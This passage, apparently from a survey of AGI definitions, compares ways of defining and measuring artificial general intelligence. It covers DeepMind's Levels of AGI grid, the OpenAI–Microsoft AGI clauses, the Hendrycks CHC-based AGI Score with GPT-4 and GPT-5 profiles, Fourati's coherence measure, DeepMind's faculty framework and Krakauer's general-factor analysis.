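- Generality: does the definition demand breadth, either across areas fixed in advance or in conditions for which nobody prepared the system?
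- Autonomy: does the definition make clear whether a system has to act on its own? A definition that allows prompting does as well here as one that forbids it. Only silence loses marks.
- Comparison: does the definition name the people, or the other standard, precisely enough for a test?
- Stability: does the threshold stay put, so that old results still mean something after a revision?

| Family | Testability | Generality | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability |
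|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task performance | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Economic substitution | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Grid of levels | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Profile of abilities | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Learning efficiency | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Rejection of the term | Low | Not scored | Not scored | Not scored | Not scored |

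Task performance gets the lowest marks partly because of the example Aguilera Briones chose. The other measuring families are scored on a real text, such as OpenAI's charter, while task performance is scored on a composite of common phrases that names no tasks, comparison group or pass mark. Someone claiming AGI who set all three beforehand would still be measuring task performance, and would deserve much better marks.

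Alongside the scores, Aguilera Briones audits who controls each definition: who wrote it, who gains from a verdict, who certifies that a system has met it, whether outsiders can check or appeal, and who may change it. The audit produces no score, because a definition does not become false when its author profits from it. Google DeepMind employees wrote "Levels of AGI" and used it to rate Google's own chatbot Bard, and no outside body certifies the ratings. The foundation behind ARC-AGI publishes its rules and the changes between versions, but still controls the design of the tasks. OpenAI's charter does not say who would certify an AGI, and the company could gain from a verdict either way, since claiming to have reached AGI helps it raise money and denying it may put off regulation.

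Under this procedure, the claim of AGI based on outperforming a well-educated adult holds only under a task-performance definition, and only for someone who accepts the chosen tasks as broad enough. It failed under the other definitions for different reasons. On the DeepMind grid, the language models in question were at the lowest AI level. Hendrycks and colleagues had found them badly lacking in long-term memory, so they did not match an educated adult across the board. Under Chollet's definition, they fell short because the best entry in a 2025 competition solved only 24% of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

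Much of the claim's appeal comes from the phrase "well-educated adult", which suggests a demanding standard. Hendrycks's definition is demanding because it requires a system to match that adult in every ability, but the claim requires only that the system outperform the adult on many individual tasks. A program that beats a graduate at sixty tasks out of a hundred but cannot remember yesterday's conversation would satisfy the claim without meeting Hendrycks's definition.

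These verdicts rest on one person's judgment, since Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, wrote the test claim and did the scoring alone. The verdicts still diverged when the definitions were sorted into two groups, those that reward output and those that reward underlying capacity, but Aguilera Briones did that sorting too. The evidence also dates from 2024 and 2025. The 24% belongs to a competition entry, which may not have been the best model of its time, and Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 have since changed the evidence for that family. The exercise is good evidence that verdicts depend on definitions, but its verdicts don't apply to any system of 2026.

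### The Levels of AGI grid

Of these definitions, only the DeepMind grid has a defined place for an early AGI. Morris and colleagues modelled it on the levels that engineers use for self-driving cars, where "partly automated" has a fairly exact meaning. Its two axes are performance, which is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality, which is the range of tasks it does that well. The grid divides generality into two columns, narrow and general. The grid's examples date from September 2023.

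| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | Not applicable | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None yet |
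| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | The grammar checker Grammarly | None yet |
| 4: Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None yet; this would be artificial superintelligence |

Morris and colleagues base the grid on six principles. They judge a system by what it can do, not how it does it, and they require both breadth and performance. They leave out physical tasks but require metacognitive ones, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. A system qualifies if it can do the tasks, even if no one has deployed it. The tasks should be ones that people value in real life, and the definition should mark stages on the way to AGI instead of a single endpoint.

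Marcus's calculator, which was a problem for the claim about GPT-4, is at Level 0. That seems slightly arbitrary, because a calculator beats every human at arithmetic and arguably belongs at Level 5 if only capability matters. Even at Level 5, it would be in the narrow column, so it would not be an early AGI.

A system's overall rating is the level it reaches on most tasks, so it can do much better on some. Morris and colleagues judged that the leading chatbots of 2023 were Competent at writing short essays and simple code, but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right. That made them Emerging AGI overall. The rating was an informed estimate, since the paper contains no benchmark, and Morris and colleagues describe their ratings as approximate until someone builds one.

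**How low the bar is** depends heavily on the task, because the comparison group changes between Level 1 and Level 2. From Level 2 upwards, the grid compares a system only with adults who have the relevant skill. If 5% of adults can program, a system at the median of that group is better than 97.5% of all adults, including those who cannot program. At Level 1, the comparison is with an unskilled person, who would probably produce no working code, so a system that writes a few correct lines passes. The same applies to translating Swedish or reading an X-ray.

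The bar is much higher for things that nearly everyone can do. An "unskilled" person can follow a conversation, notice that a story makes no sense and learn the rules of a new game. ARC-AGI-3 tests this kind of ability with unfamiliar games. GPT-5.5 could write far better code than most people, but it scored 0.43% on those games, far below the Emerging level. A tester who wants to challenge a claim of Emerging AGI should therefore test everyday abilities and learning rather than law or medicine.

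It is less clear whether one such failure is enough to refute the claim, because the paper's rules are not quite consistent. To show that a system is not an AGI at some level, one "simply" has to find tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. But the rating depends on "most" tasks, and the authors expect the required share to be very high, though probably below 100%. They give no number and call the question open.

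The same scores can lead to very different verdicts, depending on the rule for reaching a level. Suppose a system reaches the unskilled level on 95 tasks out of 100 and the median of skilled adults on 70. If a level requires 90% of the tasks, the system is an Emerging AGI. If a level requires a simple majority, the system is a Competent AGI, which Morris and colleagues regard as the best match for many older ideas of AGI. If a single serious failure disqualifies a system, this one may not be an AGI at any level.

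Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, call the grid a valuable starting point but object that generality comes in degrees rather than being all or nothing. They propose six grades, from no ability in any area (G.0) through a single speciality (G.1), a group of closely related tasks (G.2), several different areas (G.3) and the majority of human cognitive areas (G.4) to all of them (G.5). They place the Go-playing program AlphaGo at G.1 and ChatGPT-3.5 at G.3.

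The objection is a good one, because Morris and colleagues define generality as a range of tasks, which can be wider or narrower, and then reduce it to two columns. ChatGPT-3.5 and a system that could do nearly everything would both be in the "general" column, and would get the same rating if they performed at the same level. With the finer scale, somebody could say that a system is Competent across several areas but not yet across the majority, which is a useful description of a partial AGI. But the finer scale doesn't use percentiles to define operating "successfully" in an area, and it gives the same grade to a system that covers 55% of human cognitive areas and one that covers 99%. It works best as a replacement for the two columns, with the DeepMind percentiles kept for performance.

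"Levels of AGI" rates **autonomy** on a second, separate scale, which runs from AI as a tool, through consultant, collaborator and expert, to AI as an agent that acts fully on its own. In 2023 Morris and colleagues thought that full autonomy would probably have to wait for Exceptional AGI or superintelligence. Booking tennis courts does not show that Astra has reached that level, because they also expect a fully autonomous agent to behave well without continuous supervision and to know when to consult a person, and because people can give a system more freedom than its abilities justify.

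Other scales are less useful for judging a claim. By 2024, OpenAI had a five-step scale that included AI that does the work of a whole organisation. Fortune (2024) noted that DeepMind's list has no such step. *How Far Are We From AGI* (2024) has three steps. The lowest, "Embryonic AGI", represents the best AI systems of the time. The best current system reaches that step by definition, so reaching it is not evidence that the system is an early AGI.

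The DeepMind grid also helps reconcile claims that seem to contradict each other. Morris and colleagues place Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's idea of AGI at the Emerging level, Legg's at Competent and the definition in OpenAI's charter at Exceptional. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig wrote in 2023 that AGI was already here. They could have been right about Emerging AGI, and someone using OpenAI's definition could also have been right that AGI was a long way off.

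### Who gains from a definition

OpenAI's charter definition is useful because it concerns what a system can do rather than how it works, and because economic value gives testers something to measure. But Morris and colleagues object that some intelligent activity, such as art or emotional understanding, has no clear price. They also note that a system capable of valuable work may create no value because the law forbids its use or people do not want it.

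OpenAI and its largest backer, Microsoft, reportedly used a very different definition in private. According to press reports from December 2024, cited by Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, the two companies had agreed in 2023 that OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when it developed systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. This is a poor test of intelligence, because a narrow but hugely popular product could pass it and an AGI that its owner gave away would fail. It makes more sense as a commercial term, since two companies can check a sum of money much more easily than a level of cognitive ability.

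The companies needed such a term because a declaration of AGI had legal consequences. Aguilera Briones traces the arrangement through three stages using the companies' announcements and press reports. Under the terms in force from 2019, OpenAI was initially responsible for determining whether it had built an AGI. In October 2025 the companies announced that Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, and to offering OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, until AGI. OpenAI would still make the declaration, but a panel of independent experts would have to verify it. Both companies might have wanted outsiders to decide, since OpenAI could have used an early declaration to free itself from an exclusive partner, while Microsoft would have benefited from a late one.

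The arrangement lasted about six months, until the companies amended the agreement again in April 2026. Microsoft's licence became non-exclusive, and the remaining payments no longer depended on any technological milestone. The companies did not explain the change in their announcements or say whether the expert panel still has a role. Sweezy (2026) reported in June, in *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*, that the rewritten deal left Microsoft free to compete directly with OpenAI. Malik (2026) reported in late July, in *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset*, that Microsoft had given up exclusive access to OpenAI's models and products.

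When Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era that September, no payment in the published terms depended on whether he was right. Under the October 2025 terms, a formal declaration would have gone to the panel, which would have needed a definition of AGI, and Brockman gave none. The 2026 terms remove one motive for declaring AGI early, but they leave it unclear whether outsiders would still check a declaration. A company selling a model still gains commercially if people believe the model is an AGI.

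### The case for dropping the term

Some researchers would rather not use the term AGI, because it has so many definitions and so much money is involved. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, including Talia Ringer, an early critic of the claims about GPT-4, argue that AGI is a bad goal for AI research. They describe six "traps", several of which also affect anyone judging a claim about AGI.

The term "AGI" is so familiar that people assume they all mean the same thing by it, and this illusion of consensus keeps them from discussing what they disagree about. A vague term also makes bad science easier. A researcher who explores what a model can do, finds something impressive and then presents it as confirmation of AGI has not tested a hypothesis, because almost any impressive result could have been presented the same way. "Generality" is also vague. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues count eight meanings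 of it in machine learning, including variety of tasks, variety of data, success on material that wasn't in the training data, and performance that surprises people.

They also argue that choosing a definition is never purely technical, because any definition contains a judgement about which abilities are worth having. The remaining traps are adopting research goals because of luck or incentives, and excluding other disciplines and the communities that AI affects. They recommend many specific goals instead of one grand goal, with more people involved in setting them.

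They take seriously the objection that researchers should improve the definition of AGI instead of abandoning the word. They credit Morris and colleagues with bringing disagreements into the open, and admit that they cannot rule out a version of AGI that avoids the traps. But they argue that the word now carries so many hopes and fears that even careful researchers will feed the hype by using it. This seems right about headlines but is less convincing about research, because the goal they propose if the field must have a single overarching one, "supporting and benefiting human beings", is no more specific than AGI.

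Majumdar objects to the short definitions on mathematical grounds. "Human-level" fails because people differ enormously and there is no standard list of tasks for comparing them. "Able to solve any problem" fails because no possible computer can solve certain problems, such as deciding for any given program whether it will ever stop running. "Able to learn anything" conflicts with the no-free-lunch theorems, which show that no learning method beats all others on average across every conceivable problem. These objections are sound against definitions that contain the word "any", but weak against a definition with a fixed list of tasks that people can do.

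The same paper contains a proof that no computable procedure can certify AGI correctly in every case, even if the system tries to certify itself. The proof applies to procedures that must be right about every possible program, so it doesn't prevent a tester from reaching a probably correct answer about one. Testing that program on a few hundred tasks drawn at random from an agreed pool gives a good estimate of how often it succeeds.

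Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI with a different goal because they think humans are not general. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player in history, but ordinary computer programs play far better, so he is good only compared with other humans, who are bad at chess. They argue that we feel general because we cannot see what we are unable to do. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a human brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has unlimited time or memory.

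Their alternative is "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do, and can also do tasks that humans can't. They would measure it by how fast a system adapts to new tasks. Speed of learning is a clearer measure than "generality", but somebody still has to decide which tasks are "important", which is the same problem as deciding which tasks are "cognitive" or "economically valuable".

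The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving has defended using the vague term "AGI", arguing that a vague destination looks incoherent only from close by. A traveller going from Edinburgh to the Alps can go a long way before it matters which mountain they choose. Every measuring definition in the table above excludes AlphaGo and includes a machine that learns as quickly as a person and outperforms people at every kind of mental work. For decades, researchers could work towards such a machine without agreeing on exactly where AGI begins.

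This argument is a good defence of AGI as a direction for research, but it gives little support for using the word in a verdict on a particular system. People make claims about early or partial AGI when systems are close enough to it that the choice of definition can change the verdict, so anyone making such a claim has to say which definition they are using.

### Matching the definition to the purpose

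The right definition depends partly on what the verdict will be used for. Aguilera Briones chose the five criteria for settling public claims, and acknowledges that other uses would need different ones. Someone who wants early warning of danger can tolerate false alarms and may prefer a low threshold. A forecaster needs a measure that changes steadily enough to plot. A government planning for unemployment would naturally choose the economic definition, because it hardly matters for that purpose whether a system that replaces accountants can also learn new games.

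The DeepMind grid is probably the best starting point for judging whether a system is an early or partial AGI, because it separates the early stages from the later ones and specifies which people to compare the system with. Morris and colleagues did not specify the tasks or the required share of them, so the claimant has to choose both before seeing any scores. Burnell and colleagues have since proposed a way to choose which abilities to test. It also makes sense to report the result at more than one level, so that readers who disagree about where AGI begins can each apply their own threshold.

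The strength of the claim depends on the level chosen. DeepMind's researchers already rated ChatGPT an Emerging AGI as of September 2023, so people who call a 2026 system an early AGI and mean only that it is Emerging are claiming no more for it than those researchers claimed for ChatGPT three years earlier. Anyone claiming more should name the Competent level and show that the system does at least as well as the median skilled adult on most of the listed tasks.

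## Testing each part of human cognition and combining the scores

The DeepMind grid doesn't specify which tasks a system has to do. One way to choose them is to start from the abilities that psychologists already test in people. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, does this and gives GPT-5 a score of 57%, where 100% means AGI. Its co-authors include Marcus, who had ridiculed the claim about GPT-4, and Kevin McGrew, one of the psychologists who developed the theory behind the list of abilities.

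"A Definition of AGI" describes AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It compares the AI with one such adult because no one person knows everything that educated people collectively know. The definition excludes physical skills and is not a prediction of which jobs a system could take over.

### Ten abilities from the theory of intelligence tests

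The list comes from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory. Psychologists have spent more than a century giving people sets of mental tests and applying factor analysis to the scores, a statistical method that groups tests on which the same people tend to do well. CHC arranges the results in three layers, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and visual processing below it, and dozens of narrow abilities, such as remembering a list of words, at the bottom. Nearly all the major clinical intelligence tests now follow this scheme.

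Hendrycks and colleagues turned the non-physical broad abilities into ten categories and made each worth 10% of the total score. They chose equal weights because they don't know which abilities matter most. Tests of abstract reasoning are good predictors of people's performance on other mental tests, which could justify giving reasoning more weight, but the researchers doubt that the same is true of AI systems.

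Even when every ability has equal weight, the total score depends on how the abilities are divided. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes McGrew's 2009 version of the theory, which treats long-term storage and retrieval as one ability and general and specialised knowledge as two. Hendrycks and colleagues split storage from retrieval and merge the two kinds of knowledge. Scoring GPT-5 by McGrew's division, with 90% for each kind of knowledge and 20% for the combined memory ability, raises its total from 57% to 64%.

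A deeper problem is that CHC is a theory of how people differ. Factor analysis relies on variation in scores, so it can't detect an ability that every adult has to the same degree. If AGI also depends on such an ability and nobody thinks to test for it, a system could score 100% without it. A human test may also measure something different when a machine takes it. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) cites a study in which language models' rankings on human psychological questionnaires did not predict their rankings on matching practical tasks. For sexism and racism, the two rankings ran in opposite directions. Those questionnaires measure attitudes rather than abilities, so the result is a reason for caution about giving human tests to machines, but it doesn't refute the CHC-based test.

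### How a system earns its points

Each ability has several parts, and most parts are worth between one and four points out of a total of 100. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, is worth ten points: two for deduction, four for induction (finding the rule behind a pattern), two for understanding what other people believe, one for planning and one for adapting when a rule changes without warning.

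A system gets both science points by earning the top grade in two of three sciences on American Advanced Placement exams, which secondary-school students take for university credit. For adaptation, it has to make fewer than 15 errors on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the player works out a sorting rule from being told only "right" or "wrong". The induction test uses two private sets of Raven's matrices, puzzles in which the player completes a grid of shapes, and presents each set in pictures and again in words. In each format, a system gets no points for scoring below the human median, one point for scoring between the median and the 90th percentile, and two points for scoring at or above the 90th percentile.

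The tests of long-term memory storage are the most distinctive. The tester gives the system a new 3,000-word story, a phone number, or a procedure for cleaning a certain kind of data. After the equivalent of 48 hours or a week of other activity, the tester opens a new session, switches off internet search and other outside tools, and checks what the system has retained.

The definition specifies tasks, and anyone can grade a system on them by hand using the best tests available. Hendrycks and colleagues say a good score on a public dataset is usually necessary but not enough, and they recommend rephrasing questions or writing similar ones in case a company has trained on the originals. Letting graders choose the tests should help the definition outlast any one benchmark, but two careful graders can reach different totals. The published scores don't include a margin of error.

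It is also unclear what a well-educated adult would score. Full marks on the Raven's puzzles are set at a level that nine in ten people in the comparison population would miss. Few graduates could also pass the tests of multivariate calculus, musical judgement and probability without revising. The paper acknowledges that 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered all the tested areas, which takes more than a degree. If a typical graduate would score 80%, GPT-5's 57% is closer to an ordinary educated person's score than a comparison with 100% suggests. Burnell and colleagues complain that earlier frameworks, including this one, lack robust comparisons with human performance.

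### The scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5

The table gives the points for each ability, out of ten.

| Ability | What the tests cover | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Letters and words, comprehension, essays, proofreading | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | 4 | 10 |
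| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, induction, other people's beliefs, planning, adaptation | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing text, sounds and images over a short time | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Keeping new facts, stories and procedures for days | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Producing ideas quickly, and not making up facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognising, generating and reasoning about images | 0 | 4 |
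| Auditory processing | Speech, voice, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading, writing, arithmetic, reaction times, using a pointer | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Psychologists would call each model's set of separate ability scores a cognitive profile. The profiles of GPT-4 and GPT-5 are both jagged, with scores at or near the maximum for some abilities and zero for others. GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4. Ten of those points came from vision and hearing, which GPT-4 lacked according to the paper, and another 13 came from mathematics and reasoning. Neither model earned any points for storing new memories.

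A model can have some of an ability and still score zero for it in the table. GPT-4 has zero for on-the-spot reasoning, yet it put the horn back on a unicorn in the Microsoft researchers' experiment. It got zero because it missed every pass mark, including those for deduction and for understanding other people's beliefs, which are set at human level. Both models also have zero out of four for avoiding made-up facts, which requires an error rate below 5% on a set of short factual questions. The rules describe no partial credit, so a model that invents 6% of its answers would seem to get the same score as one that invents half of them.

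**No score for a 2026 model** seems to exist. In August 2026 the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, which appeared in November, used the 2025 table for a leading model's scores. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd expects GPT-5.4, a later model, would do better when running as an agent, especially on memory, but doubts it would reach 100% on every ability. Todd also guesses that 100% would not be enough for AGI, because some missing abilities will be hard to benchmark.

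The 57% score is therefore for a model from 2025, and GPT-6 Astra has no AGI Score. Anyone scoring it will have to decide what counts as remembering.

### When one ability stands in for another

Language models have ways of working around their weak points, which Hendrycks and colleagues call "capability contortions". Two of them concern memory.

A model that can't store anything new can still use whatever is in its context window, the text it can take in at one time. If a programmer's whole project fits in the window, the model can answer questions about it as though it had worked on it for months. In CHC terms, a very large working memory compensates for the lack of long-term storage. "A Definition of AGI" argues that this workaround is slow and takes a lot of computation, that too much material overloads the model's attention, and that it fails when a job depends on weeks of accumulated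 experience.

The other workaround is to let the model search for facts it would otherwise make up. This improves its answers by compensating for unreliable recall of what it learned in training. It can also distract from the model's lack of any lasting record of its own experience, because a search engine can't retrieve what a user told the model in an earlier conversation.

One might reply that people do the same. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) compares testing a tool-using model without its tools to measuring a literate person's intelligence while forbidding them to write anything down. Burnell and colleagues also favour testing the whole system, and would give the human comparison group the same tools. On this view, notes that an agent saves to a file and reads the next morning count as part of its memory, as a diary counts as part of a person's.

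Both sides have a point, and the disagreement greatly affects how a current system scores. According to Aguilera Briones, CHC theory leaves the memory conditions, among other choices, to the tester, who should disclose them. If notes count, an agent could probably recall a phone number or a shopping list after 48 hours, and its memory score would no longer be zero. It might still fail to recognise a voice it heard two days earlier or to apply a user's correction without a reminder, and the definition includes tests for both. It would be sensible to run the memory tests both with and without the system's notes and publish both results. If the system with notes does as well as a person over several weeks of real work, it is hard to see what practical limitation a zero without notes would still represent.

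### From ten scores to one number

Hendrycks and colleagues add up the points, which is the same as averaging the ten abilities equally. They warn that the total could be misleading, because a system could score 90% overall and zero on long-term memory storage, a form of amnesia that would severely limit it. They therefore recommend publishing the score for each ability alongside the total. They also compare a mind to an engine, whose weakest parts limit its power. That comparison fits badly with an average, in which high scores on some abilities make up for low scores on others.

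Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, tries to bring the arithmetic into line with the engine. He uses the power mean, a family of averages with an adjustable exponent p:

M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p),

where s₁ to s₁₀ are the scores for the ten abilities, each out of 100. With p = 1 this is the plain average. As p falls, low scores pull the result down further.

GPT-5's ten scores are 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30, so the plain average is 57. The power mean with p = 0.5 is the square of the average of the scores' square roots. The roots average about 7.005, which gives a power mean of about 49. At p = 0 the power mean becomes the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of all ten scores multiplied together. It is zero because one of the scores is zero. As p approaches minus infinity, the power mean approaches the lowest score, which is also zero.

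Fourati doesn't want to pick one exponent. His coherence measure is the average height of the curve between p = −1 and p = 1:

coherence = ½ ∫ M(p) dp, from p = −1 to p = 1.

This gives 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4. He used an earlier total of 58% for GPT-5, but the one-point difference hardly affects the result.

The table applies each rule to GPT-5's scores and to two invented profiles. The first raises GPT-5's score for memory storage from 0 to 30, a change Fourati also tried. The second has a zero for memory storage and nine perfect scores, like the amnesiac system Hendrycks and colleagues warn about.

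| Rule | What one assumes by using it | GPT-5 | GPT-5 with 30 for memory storage | Nine perfect scores and a zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | A point gained anywhere makes up for a point lost anywhere else | 57% | 60% | 90% |
| Power mean, p = 0.5 | Strengths make up for weaknesses, but only in part | 49% | 57% | 81% |
| Coherence measure | Several views about trade-offs deserve equal weight | 24% | about 54% | about 38% |
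| Geometric mean | Doubling one score makes up for halving another, but nothing makes up for a zero | 0% | 54% | 0% |
| Minimum | Nothing makes up for the weakest ability | 0% | 30% | 0% |

The middle columns show a weakness in the coherence measure. A modest improvement in one ability out of ten raises the plain average by three points and the coherence measure by about thirty. Fourati regards such jumps as a virtue because fixing a bottleneck should matter more than improving a strength. But most of this jump comes from raising a score above zero, and the measure is extremely sensitive to how one treats a zero.

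Fourati's table gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16% rather than 0% because he replaces every zero with one millionth of a perfect score, so that the formulas for negative exponents still work. The choice of number has a large effect. Using 1% instead would give GPT-5 a geometric mean of about 39% and a coherence score of about 36%, while an exact zero would give a coherence score of about 22%. A model gets zero whenever it misses all the pass marks, whether narrowly or completely, so the grades don't show which of these values fits GPT-5.

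The same problem affects Fourati's argument that even 24% is too high. He also takes geometric means within each ability, which lowers GPT-5's score for on-the-spot reasoning from 70% to 19%, or to 5% if each part counts equally. GPT-5 passed the tests of deduction, planning and understanding other people's beliefs, and got half marks for induction. The drop comes from a single point it missed on the card-sorting test.

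As outside support, Fourati notes that versions of GPT-5 scored between about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, which is closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak evidence because a benchmark's designers decide how hard to make it, and with easier puzzles the same model would have matched the plain average instead.

*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (Chojecki, 2025) proposes a simpler alternative, in which a system reaches a level only if it passes a threshold in every family of tests. With a threshold of 50%, GPT-5 would pass in five of the ten abilities and fail in working memory, both kinds of long-term memory, vision and speed. Someone still has to choose the threshold, but the result doesn't depend on how close to zero a failing score is, and the list of failures is more useful than a percentage.

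### What "57% of an AGI" could mean

The 57% means that GPT-5 earned 57 of the 100 points on a particular checklist. It doesn't mean that GPT-5 can do 57% of what an educated person can do, or that developers have done 57% of the work. The remaining points may be much harder or much easier to earn than the first ones. Ten of the missing 43 points are for long-term memory storage, described in the paper as perhaps the most significant bottleneck. Another seven are for speed, partly because the model was slow to handle images and sound.

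Whether the plain average is a fair summary depends on how real tasks combine abilities. If each task needed only one of the ten, and all ten came up equally often, strengths and weaknesses would balance out and the average would describe the system quite well. If every task needed all ten, a system with no memory would fail at everything, and the minimum would be the right rule. Real work is somewhere in between. Answering a chemistry question requires no memory of yesterday, while managing a project for a month requires a great deal. Burnell and colleagues say researchers still need to find out how much each ability matters for practical tasks, and until they do, any choice of exponent is a guess.

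The strictest rules, the geometric mean and the minimum, would give a blind person an overall score of zero because of the zero for visual processing, yet blind people plainly have general intelligence. Burnell and colleagues accept that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently. A zero for storing memories seems more serious than a zero for vision, because a system that can't retain anything new can't learn a job. This is a reason to treat some abilities as essential and others as optional, which none of the formulas above does.

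Whether these scores make GPT-5 a partial AGI depends on what the term means. GPT-5 qualifies if the term means that some abilities are at human level and others are missing, since it has two of the ten in full (mathematics, and reading and writing) and nearly has a third, general knowledge. If every ability must be present at a beginner's level, it fails on these tests because it scored zero on long-term memory storage. The total score of 57% is compatible with either conclusion.

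### Google DeepMind's framework

Burnell and colleagues published a rival list of ten cognitive faculties in March 2026. They drew on experiments, brain imaging and studies of patients rather than on how people's test scores vary. Eight of the faculties are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions, which include planning and resisting impulses. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

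The 2025 definition has no separate category for attention or for metacognition, which is a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking, and it spreads social understanding across several categories. Speed makes up a tenth of the AGI Score, but DeepMind doesn't count it as a faculty because it depends partly on hardware. Burnell and colleagues would measure it separately. Without speed, GPT-5's average across the other nine abilities is 60%.

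Their procedure has three steps:

1. Test the system on many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be hidden from developers, vary in format and difficulty, and isolate the faculty in question as far as possible. An independent third party should check both the tasks and the results.
2. Give the same tasks to a large sample of people, with the same instructions and the same tools. The sample should be representative of adults who have finished upper secondary school.
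3. For each faculty, work out what percentage of the people the system outperforms, along with the uncertainty in that figure.

Comparing a system with a group of people makes its results easier to interpret than points on a checklist. Readers can understand "better than 70% of adults at reasoning" without knowing where the pass marks were set, which they would need to know to interpret a score of seven out of ten. DeepMind's median is lower than the level of a well-educated adult, which the 2025 definition uses, so a system could match the median in every faculty and still fall short of that definition.

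The framework has no total score. Under the framework, a system below the human median in even one faculty has significant weaknesses and is likely to struggle in at least some real situations. A system above the median in all ten faculties is likely to do well in many real situations. The strongest description applies only to a system at the 99th percentile in every faculty, which could match almost anyone in the sample at anything tested.

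Few people are likely to be above the median in all ten faculties. If scores follow a bell curve and the correlation between any two faculties is 0.5, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, only one person in eleven would be. With no correlation, it would be about one in a thousand. Most people would therefore have a "significant weakness" by this standard. That is acceptable for a demanding test of AGI, but someone judging a claim of partial AGI should look at how far below the median a system falls, because a score at the 45th percentile is an ordinary human weakness, unlike a score below that of every person in the sample.

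This is still a plan, and the profiles in the paper belong to three hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues do not think existing benchmarks are good enough to produce real ones. There are large gaps in the tests for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition, and many of the better benchmarks for other abilities are public, so models may have trained on them. Burnell and colleagues say they are working with academic researchers on hidden tests. The AGI Score, by contrast, has real results for two models but no measured human baseline for the total.

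### Whether model scores share a general factor

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that a single quantity, general intelligence or *g*, explains this. If AI models had something similar, scores on a few tests might predict the rest, which would reduce the need to measure ten abilities separately.

Krakauer looked for such a factor by treating models as test-takers. He collected published scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025. More than half of the scores were missing, so the main analysis covers the 19 models with scores on each of five benchmarks, which test general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science.

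Krakauer used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that accounts for the most variation between models. If scores on the five benchmarks were uncorrelated, the best combination would account for about a fifth of the variation. In his data it accounts for 90%, compared with the usual 40–60% for people. An earlier study by Ilić and Gignac found about 66% across 591 models and 12 tests.

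Part of the 90% comes from newer models being better at nearly everything. To remove this effect, Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores by release date and analysed only how far each model was above or below the line. The general factor fell to 77%, which is still higher than in people. This is good evidence that models unusually good for their date on one of these benchmarks tend to be good on the others too.

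The "fall" in his title is less certain. Krakauer also analysed separate periods, using four of the benchmarks. The factor accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven from the following months, and 64% among four released from September 2024 onwards, when models that reason at length before answering began to appear. He sees only suggestive evidence that a second factor was emerging, which separates models that search deeply for an answer from those that recall widely. Four models are too few for the standard check, which compares the result with randomly shuffled data, and it found only one factor in the larger groups. Saturation may also explain some of the decline, since small accidental differences matter more when most models score near the top of a benchmark.

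Krakauer also argues that the general factor conceals trade-offs, in which models gain one skill at the expense of another. After he removed the factor, seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks were negative, and the average was −0.24. This is much weaker evidence than it appears, because removing the factor would produce an average of about −0.25 even if there were no trade-offs. The five benchmarks contribute almost equally to the factor, so what is left of each model's scores after removing it must add up to about zero, and a higher remainder on one benchmark has to be offset by lower ones on others. Some individual patterns, such as the strong link between competition mathematics and graduate science, may still be real.

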